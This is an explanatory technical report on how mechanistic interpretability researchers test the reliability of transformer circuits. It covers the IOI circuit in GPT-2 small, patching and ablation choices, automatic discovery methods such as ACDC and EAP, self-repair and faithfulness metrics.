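# How to test the reliability of transformer circuits with perturbations and information measures

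## Circuits, circuit claims and the meanings of reliable

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail for a person to follow the steps. Much of this research looks for circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers claim produce one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. This report covers circuits in transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

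A circuit claim is empirical and can fail in several ways. The circuit may not do what the full network does, or a second search on new sentences may find a different circuit. People use "reliable" to mean the absence of either fault, and they also use it in at least three other senses.

### The transformer as a graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Between input and output, the model keeps a vector for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding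 and the outputs of all earlier layers.

Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, read from the stream and write to it. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Its query and key inputs determine which positions it reads from, and its value input determines what information it moves. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own result to the stream. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately.

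Since the stream is a sum, a component in layer 9 reads the output of every component in layers 0 to 8. Researchers draw this as a computational graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one component can read what another wrote. Much of the circuits literature uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, which is tiny by present standards. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small's graph. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately gives the same total, with 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output.

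### Indirect object identification

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who took apart one small skill of GPT-2 small. They call it indirect object identification, or IOI. The model receives this clean prompt:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

It should continue with "Mary". A corrupted prompt changes the one word that settles the answer:

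> When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to

Now Mary and John are equally good answers, and the model scores them about equally. The grammar and the rest of the wording stay the same, so any difference inside the model between the two runs comes from changing that one name.

Wang and colleagues measured the skill by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so at 3.56 the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

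Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has occurred before, and where. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read the signal and pass it to the name mover heads, whose attention then shifts away from John. Name movers copy whichever name they attend to, in this case Mary. Previous token heads and induction heads supply the same duplicate signal by another route. Negative name mover heads push the output away from the right answer; Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the loss when the model is wrong. Backup name movers do not normally move the name to the output, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the regular name movers at once, the backups surprisingly took over and the logit difference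 fell by only 5%.

Testing such a claim means running the circuit alone. Hanna and colleagues do it by mixing two runs. For each component v, they set the input to

input(v) = Σ [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ], summed over all edges u → v

Here z(u) is what component u writes in the current run, z′(u) is what it wrote on the corrupted prompt, and i is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is the model on the corrupted prompt. A good circuit keeps the output near the first case although nearly all edges carry corrupted values. (Some researchers fill in zeros or averages instead, and the choice affects the result.)

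### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The logit difference compares two names and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. To compare whole output distributions, researchers borrow from information theory.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ p · log₂ p

Suppose a model can answer only "Mary" or "John". If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. If it gives Mary 0.9 and John 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; one bit is 0.693 nats.)

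KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution Q lies from a reference distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p · log₂(p / q)

Let P be the model's output distribution on the clean prompt, (0.9, 0.1), and let Q be the even split, (0.5, 0.5), that a corrupted prompt gives. The divergence of P from Q is 0.9 · log₂(1.8) + 0.1 · log₂(0.2), or 0.53 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.74 bits, so a paper should state which order it used. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

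Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the average entropy left in Y once X is known. Let X be the correct name, Mary or John equally often, and Y the name that the model outputs. If the model is right 90% of the time whichever name is correct, Y has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.47 bits remain once X is known, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A perfect model would reach 1 bit, and random guessing would give 0. Mutual information depends on the input distribution as well as on the model. If Mary is the correct name in nine prompts out of ten, the same model, still 90% accurate for each name, yields only 0.21 bits, because the correct name is less uncertain to begin with. Effective information, a measure of how strongly a system's output depends on its input, addresses this by using an intervention to fix the input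 distribution.

### What a circuit claim fixes

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define "circuit" operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task. They acknowledge that the result depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures faithfulness. Anyone who writes "this is the IOI circuit" is therefore committed to at least seven choices, stated or not. The table compares the manual circuit of Wang and colleagues with the IOI circuits that Hanna and colleagues later found automatically.

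| What the claim fixes | Manual circuit (2022) | Automatic circuits (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small |
| Behaviour | Logit difference between the two names | The same, with KL divergence as an alternative |
| Input distribution | 15 templates with random names, places and items | 1,000 sentences from the same generator |
| Granularity | An attention head at a token position | Edges between heads and MLP blocks |
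| Counterfactual | Average activation over sentences with three unrelated names | Activation on the same sentence with the second "John" changed |
| Scoring method | Patching of paths, worked backwards by hand from the output | Patching of single edges, or gradient estimates of it |
| Size threshold | 26 heads, after inspection of effect sizes | 30 to 2,000 edges, aiming at 1–2% of edges and 85% of performance |

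The choice of counterfactual helps determine which components appear in a circuit. A component that behaves identically on the clean and corrupted prompts gets a score of zero, however much the task depends on it. For example, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names removes the information about which name occurred twice but keeps the information that those positions hold names, so heads that detect only the latter will not appear in the circuit.

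Describing a circuit in terms of attention heads can also hide its dependence on other components. Wang and colleagues left all MLP blocks running. Knocking out any single block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first destroyed the model's ability to perform IOI. The claim that 26 heads perform IOI therefore means that they do so with the MLP blocks intact.

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark paper, reports that circuit metrics largely lack a standard. The benchmark scores each discovery method at many circuit sizes so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single cut-off. Comparing circuits of nodes with circuits of edges also requires a common measure of size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a counting rule in which including a node means including all its outgoing edges.

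### From prompts to a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe circuit discovery as an estimation problem with three steps: score the edges on each prompt, average the scores over a dataset, and select edges.

Researchers score each edge by activation patching. They run the model on the clean prompt, replace what the edge carries with what it carried on the corrupted prompt, let everything downstream recompute, and record the change in output. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 2.9, the edge scores −0.6 on that pair of prompts. Another pair will give a different score, so researchers average over the dataset and use the result to estimate the edge's mean effect over all the prompts the dataset is supposed to represent. Selection then uses these averages to decide which edges to include in the circuit. With a cut-off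 of 0.100, an edge that averages 0.101 is included and one that averages 0.099 is left out, though changing a few sentences in the dataset could reverse both decisions.

According to Méloux and colleagues, computing exact scores takes two forward passes per edge for each prompt pair, or about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small and 1,000 sentences. The three best-known automatic methods differ mainly in how they avoid this computation.

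*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which combines the three steps into one. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each edge it substitutes the corrupted activation and computes the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph, averaged over the dataset. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge. Each test depends on the removals before it, and in one of the paper's experiments the order of the tests changed the result. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found. It was less successful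 at finding components that work against the right answer, and on IOI it recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment on each edge by an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean activation by the gradient of the output metric at the clean prompt:

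score(u → v) ≈ (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∂L/∂input(v)

Here L is the metric, or a loss made from it. The formula is a straight-line extrapolation, slope times distance. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges for one prompt pair. The researcher averages the scores over pairs and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. Syed and colleagues say that the compute ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. This seems to be a mistake, since ACDC makes one test per edge and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, but EAP still needs far less compute. Its scores are also rough estimates. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects.

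EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, corrects one failure of that extrapolation. Take a model with a single activation z and loss max(0, 1 − z), with z = 2 on the clean prompt and z = 0 on the corrupted one. Patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the slope at z = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues average the gradient at several blends of the two inputs. With their usual five steps, z is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the average slope is −0.4. Multiplying by the difference of −2 gives 0.8, much closer to the true change of 1. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. Plain EAP cannot use it because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean prompt, where its gradient is zero. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model at least as well as EAP circuits. On IOI, measured by logit difference, both levelled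 off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8. Later work varies the method further; *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for instance, uses a different gradient rule, RelP, and keeps the rest of the procedure.

### What reliable can mean

Most papers that call a circuit good mean that it is faithful, or that it reproduces the model's behavior. The IOI circuit, for example, recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. This test uses one fixed circuit and one distribution of prompts. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads and found it about as faithful, so a circuit can score high while missing components.

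Reliable can also mean that rerunning the discovery pipeline on new prompts returns the same edges. If two circuits of 20 edges share 15, their Jaccard index is 15 divided by the 25 edges found in either, or 0.6. Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the prompts often changes the circuit substantially. A faithfulness test cannot detect this, because each circuit can pass it on its own.

Different edges may not matter if the circuits behave alike. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits for a copying task from prompts with rarer words and from prompts with more common words. The edges differed, but the circuits appeared to carry out the same computation. That may be enough for someone who wants to predict or control the model, but not for someone who wants to identify which heads perform the computation.

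Whether a circuit is unique is a separate question, which more data does not settle. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, either of which suffices for the answer. Each alone is perfectly faithful, so measuring faithfulness on more prompts cannot favor one over the other. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues distinguish it from the instability they measured, some of which may come from small samples or crude estimates and could shrink if these were improved.

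These four questions concern a circuit's record over many prompts. The fifth is whether the circuit is working coherently on a single prompt. Wang and colleagues built passages in which an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", repeats the right name, so that both names occur twice. GPT-2 small favours the wrong name on 23% of these passages. An average over all the passages does not identify the ones it gets wrong. Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, hypothesises that a circuit's internal consistency differs between prompts the model answers correctly and prompts on which it makes things up, and proposes the Effective-Information Consistency Score (EICS) to measure that consistency from one forward pass. EICS takes the circuit as given, so it does not test whether the circuit is faithful, would be found again,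 behaves like its rivals or is the only candidate. Krasnovsky notes that the score is only as meaningful as the circuit it is computed on, and leaves tests on language models to later work.

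## Choosing the perturbation

Every test of a circuit replaces some activations and measures the effect on the output. The result depends on the replacement values, whether the rest of the network runs on the clean or the corrupted prompt, and how much of the network changes at once. Two papers that differ in any of these choices can report quite different importance for the same head in the same model.

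### What to put in place of an activation

Replacing an activation can lower a model's performance in two ways. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls them deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the current prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model may treat the prompt as a different one, or later components may receive a combination of signals that no training text produced. Someone measuring a component's importance usually wants only the effect of deletion, but the drop in performance includes both effects.

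| Replacement | Procedure | What the change in output measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Set the activation to 0 | Removing everything the component writes |
| Mean | Set it to its average over a dataset | Removing what varies from prompt to prompt |
| Resampled | Copy it from a run on another prompt, usually a matched corrupted one | The difference between the two prompts |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the token embeddings, then restore one activation | How much of the lost answer that activation brings back |
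| Optimal | Train a constant that harms the output as little as possible | The loss that no constant could avoid |

Zero ablation needs neither a dataset nor a second prompt. The *reward-lens* paper (2026), which describes a library for interpreting reward models, lists it for cases where no contrasting pair exists, but also calls it out-of-distribution by construction. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, an activation of zero has no special meaning to the model. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one. The task information is in the difference of 1, but zero ablation changes the activation by 5, to a value that later components may never have received in training.

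Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such replacements on a common scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the clean and corrupted activations, and Δ is the corrupted activation minus the clean one. The clean activation has a dose λ of +1 and the corrupted one a dose of −1. For the neuron above, zero ablation gives a dose of 2 · 4.5 / (−1) = −9, far outside the range from −1 to +1 between the corrupted and clean activations.

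Mean ablation usually stays closer to that range, but if the dataset mean is 4.5 and a particular pair has activations of 5 and 4.9, substituting the mean is also a dose of −9. The mean may also be a value that no prompt produces. For example, the average output of a head that writes either "Mary" or "John" is half of each. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) raise this point in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* about the averages that Wang and colleagues used for IOI.

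A value copied from a real run is one the model can produce. A matched prompt also keeps most of the sentence constant, so the test isolates one feature. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend corrupted prompts over zeros and means for these reasons. Copying can still spoof, because one component now carries information about Sally while the rest of the network is processing John. Designing the pairs also takes ingenuity, and some behaviours may have no good pairs.

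Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI using two kinds of corrupted prompt, to test how much the prompt's design matters. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, one induction head (head 5 in layer 5) ranked second. When they only swapped the two names, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26. These heads help to detect repetition, and one name still occurs twice after the swap. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes for finding out what a component tracks, and a wide range of changes for confirming a whole circuit.

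Adding Gaussian noise to a prompt's embeddings avoids the need to design a second prompt. Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to find where a model stores facts. They added noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", which made the model less likely to answer "Paris", and then restored clean activations to see which ones brought the answer back. The results depend heavily on the noise level, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that with slightly less noise the model can still find the right answer. Méloux and colleagues vary the noise level to control the strength of the intervention. Noisy embeddings also may not match any word. Li and Janson repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, with a trained constant in place of the noise. The constant separated the components that mattered from those that did not more clearly than noise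 had. The most important group of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, against at most 20.2% with noise, while the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's constant is the one that keeps the ablated model's output closest to the full model's, on average over the task:

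a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

M(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss such as KL divergence. Gradient descent starts with a at the component's mean activation and adjusts it to reduce the average loss. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of the constants it might draw, and an average cannot be below the minimum.

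On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under random resampling. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other methods entirely to spoofing, since a constant contains no information about the individual prompt. Optimal ablation also ranked components similarly to matched corrupted prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

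The case for optimal ablation is less clear for whole circuits. Circuits with 1,000 edges had a loss 32% lower under optimal ablation than with corrupted prompts, and 88% lower than with random resampling. But the constants are trained on the task. They cannot encode whether the answer is Mary or John, but they could encode that the answer is a name, and a circuit that relies on such help does less by itself than its score suggests. The definition also allows constants outside the range of natural activations. The best constants change with the circuit, so methods such as ACDC, which try thousands of candidate circuits, cannot retrain them each time. Optimal ablation is most useful for checking whether a large effect under another method is mostly spoofing.

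### Noising and denoising

Noising starts from a clean run and replaces one part with its corrupted value. If performance drops, the part was necessary, given everything else in the run. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one part to its clean value. If the right answer returns, the part was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric, and two small circuits show why. Let A and B both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

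| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with B noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with B denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, noising either input changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. Denoising just one leaves the output at 0, so denoising misses both. In the OR circuit, noising misses both inputs because either one alone keeps the output at 1, while denoising finds both.

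Most discovery methods use noising and therefore have trouble with OR circuits, where either of two inputs, A or B, is enough to produce the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works out what each kind of method recovers. If ACDC tests A first, the output doesn't change, so ACDC removes A. Removing B as well would break the output, so ACDC keeps B. If it tested B first, it would keep A instead. This is one way the order of the tests can change a circuit. When the inputs' effects simply add together, noising and denoising both find all the inputs.

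Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the resulting circuits. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, edges that appear only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates, and edges that appear in both belong to sums. In the IOI circuit, the OR gates they found almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions. The classification requires circuits of about equal size, since a larger noising circuit will contain additive edges that look like parts of AND gates. The combined circuits were no more faithful than circuits from noising alone, but they were more complete, as removing them from the model did more damage.

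Denoising can also attribute one component's contribution to another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean activation already includes the information the head copied, so the result doesn't show that the head is unnecessary.

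Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how far the two directions differ in real models. The difference between a component's noising effect and its denoising effect is an interaction:

interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

Each term is the output of one run. For input A, the terms give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND circuit and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR circuit. The interaction is zero if the rest of the network responds linearly, and it tends to grow with the distance between the clean and corrupted activations. For GPT-2 small's attention heads, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task where one word changes from singular to plural. On IOI with three unrelated names it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

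The choice between denoising and noising can change which IOI heads seem important. Denoising ranks head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, first of all 144 heads, with an effect of 2.58 on the logit difference, while noising ranks it twelfth, with an effect of 0.29. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them there. A researcher who runs only one direction on such prompts should expect to miss entire classes of heads.

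### Nodes, edges and positions

Patching a node changes what every later component reads from it. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, so one node patch tests 409 connections together. Patching an edge changes only one of these connections. Patching along a chosen route of edges is called path patching. Edge patching can distinguish two structures that look the same under node patching. A head may influence the output only through a second head, or it may write to the output directly while the second head amplifies or dampens the result. The direct edge to the output matters only in the second case.

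The distinction also matters when evaluating a finished circuit. A common shortcut keeps all the outgoing edges of every component that has at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Testing a claim about edges therefore requires keeping the unselected edges corrupted.

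A researcher must also choose between patching a component at all token positions and patching it at just one. Patching all positions at once takes fewer runs but does not show where in the sentence the component acts. Wang and colleagues had to patch single positions to establish where each class of IOI head acts. Patching single positions requires prompts that line up token by token. If a name in the corrupted prompt takes two tokens instead of one, every later token shifts by one position. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches and patching individual paths once the search has narrowed.

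### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far show whether a component matters, but a full explanation also includes what information each component carries. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests this. The researcher replaces activations, even inside the circuit, with values from other prompts that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour persists.

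In the "Nobel Peace" example, the hypothesis is that the head passes the neuron information about only the first word, and that the neuron gets the second word directly from its embedding. To test this, the researcher can feed the head's path from a run on "Nobel" followed by a random word, feed the direct path from a random word followed by "Peace", and fill in everything else from unrelated prompts. The neuron should still produce "Prize". If the head also passed on information about the second word, that information would now be wrong and the answer would probably be worse.

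This is a stricter test than ordinary ablation, which leaves the circuit's own activations untouched and so cannot detect a wrong account of what they mean. Passing it still doesn't prove the hypothesis. Researchers usually average the score over many prompts, so gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. Two different hypotheses can also both pass.

### Self-repair

Ablating a component can have a small effect because the rest of the network compensates. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda report that this restored about 70% of the effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair,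 though a small loss usually remained.

Work in 2026 has measured the effect more precisely and cast doubt on the original account of it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups were therefore responsible for much of the repair.

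Gong and colleagues find such backups without knowing them in advance by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranking heads by the increase. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method was not just responding to general disruption. The method also worked when they fixed the network's layer normalisation, which rescales activations and which Rushing and Nanda had identified as one source of repair. The ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests covering four mechanisms, but the agreement was weak, with a mean rank correlation of 0.12.

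Ahmad and colleagues propose that compensating components push against the main signal all the time, rather than switching on, and that weakening the signal weakens their opposition. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on a task of judging statements true or false, they varied the strength of the perturbation to the one or two neurons that accounted for most of the verdict. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at three perturbation strengths predicted the effects at two others well. This evidence covers one task and components chosen because their weights visibly favour or suppress words about truth. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the main signal.

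Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues complicate both accounts. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, but three of these had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The effect of another backup head grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and one switched from harming the task to helping it. "Backup" seems to cover several kinds of behaviour, so a single explanation probably won't fit every head.

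Whichever account is right, a small effect from ablating one component does not show that the component is unimportant. Ablating a group of components can also mislead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit. The other heads helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit was ablated. Before dismissing a component, a researcher should ablate it again with the suspected main components already removed.

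### Finite and infinitesimal changes

Ablation replaces an activation with a new value, while a derivative describes only the effect of an extremely small change. Li and Janson note that gradients remain local in this sense even when averaged over many inputs.

The two disagree most under saturation, which is why EAP can give a score of zero to an edge that matters. A smooth curve such as y = tanh(z), which flattens out near 1, causes nearly the same error. At z = 4, setting z to zero lowers y by 0.9993, but the slope times the distance predicts a drop of only 0.005. The estimate can also be too large. If y = 1 − z², moving z from 0.5 to −0.5 leaves y unchanged, but the slope at the starting point predicts a change of 1.

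The OR circuit is saturated too, since with B at 1 a small reduction in A makes no difference. As a smooth function, it is 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), and its slope with respect to A is 1 − B, which is zero on the clean prompt. EAP therefore misses both inputs. ACDC finds one of them at its second step, but EAP has no second step. EAP-IG averages the slope while both inputs fall from 1 to 0 together. That average is 0.5, so each input gets half the credit. This divides their joint effect sensibly, but it no longer estimates the effect of noising A alone, which is zero.

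Derivatives have one advantage over ablation because a tiny change keeps the network close to activations it really produces. Perturbations of intermediate size offer a compromise. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was nearly linear between the clean and corrupted activations and saturated beyond the corrupted one, so a few measurements inside that range can show whether a linear estimate is safe. The same caution applies to EICS, whose Jacobians are derivatives taken at the current prompt. A saturated edge can have a Jacobian close to zero even though ablating it would destroy the behaviour.

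## Scoring how well a circuit reproduces the model

To score a circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the model and measure how close the resulting probability distribution over the next token is to the full model's. They use at least five scores for this, and the same circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

### Five scores on one prompt

Take an invented model that knows only three words, "Mary", "John" and "the". It reads the IOI prompt, where the right answer is "Mary", and a researcher tests two candidate circuits on it. The two simplest scores compare the right answer with the wrong one. The logit difference does this with logits, and the probability difference does the same with probabilities:

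probability difference = P(Mary) − P(John)

The probability difference is convenient when a task has several right answers. On Greater-Than, for example, researchers sum the probabilities of all the later years and subtract those of the other years.

KL divergence compares the whole distributions, with the full model's as the reference. Circuit error, which Méloux and colleagues use, looks only at the top answer:

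circuit error = share of prompts on which the circuit and the model answer differently

Finally, normalised faithfulness divides the circuit's change from the corrupted to the clean prompt by the full model's change. Here m is the logit difference or the probability difference:

faithfulness = (m(circuit, clean) − m(model, corrupted)) / (m(model, clean) − m(model, corrupted))

The corrupted run is the baseline because a circuit with no edges gives exactly that output. Such a circuit therefore scores 0, and the full model scores 1.

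| | Model, clean | Model, corrupted | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Mary) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| P(John) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| P(the) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Logit difference | 2.08 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| Probability difference | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| KL divergence from the clean run, in bits | 0 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 2.67 |
| Circuit error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
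| Faithfulness, by logit difference | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness, by probability difference | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

Circuit 1 recovers about half of the model's behaviour by either version of faithfulness. Circuit 2 gets a perfect score by logit difference because Mary is still eight times as probable as John, but the circuit would complete the sentence with "the". That score may be enough to support a claim that the circuit chooses between the names, but showing that it reproduces the model's output also requires KL divergence or circuit error.

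Circuit error is also coarse. The corrupted run still puts Mary first, so a circuit with no edges has an error of 0 on this prompt. Circuit error is more informative over a dataset, and Méloux and colleagues found it highly correlated with KL divergence in all their experiments. It differs from accuracy because a circuit that copies the model's mistakes has both low circuit error and low accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues report both accuracy and KL divergence for their 75 circuits. The divergences ranged from 0.21 to 0.71, and every circuit from a model with at least 160 million parameters kept at least 80% of that model's accuracy.

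KL divergence is infinite if the circuit gives some word a probability of exactly zero and the model does not. The formula that turns logits into probabilities never gives exactly zero, but a computer rounds very small numbers down to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, had this problem with Pythia-160M and reported logit and probability differences instead. Working with log-probabilities throughout usually avoids it.

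### Better than the model, or like the model

A faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Whether that is good depends on the goal. *MIB* points out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding every part that affects it, including those that hurt performance. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may do well on the first goal and badly on the second.

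The benchmark therefore has two scores. Both use faithfulness f at many circuit sizes, where k is the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps:

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. The benchmark estimates both areas from f measured at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The two scores can rank discovery methods differently. For example, if there were only two sizes with equal weight, a method with faithfulness of 1.4 and 1.0 would get a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. A method with 0.9 and 1.0 would get a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.05, so it would rank lower on CPR but higher on CMD.

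### The same circuit under different tests

A circuit's score also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then rescored published circuits, changing one part of the method at a time.

The IOI circuit's published score of 87% came from ablating whole attention heads, replacing their activations with averages at the token positions outside the circuit. Ablating edges instead of heads gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100%. Ablating all token positions lowered the score, as did using activations from single corrupted prompts instead of averages, although for edges this second difference was not statistically significant. Averaging over a larger set of prompts raised the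 score. The circuit did better on sentences where the repeated name came first in the opening pair than on those where it came second.

On another task, Pythia-2.8B has to recall which of three sports a player is known for. With mean ablation, a fully ablated model is right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When activations are instead replaced with those from a corrupted prompt, it is never right, because that prompt always names a player of a different sport, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The published circuit also scored 0% under this test. The researchers who found it wanted to locate where the recall happens and did not claim to have the whole circuit, so this result doesn't refute them.

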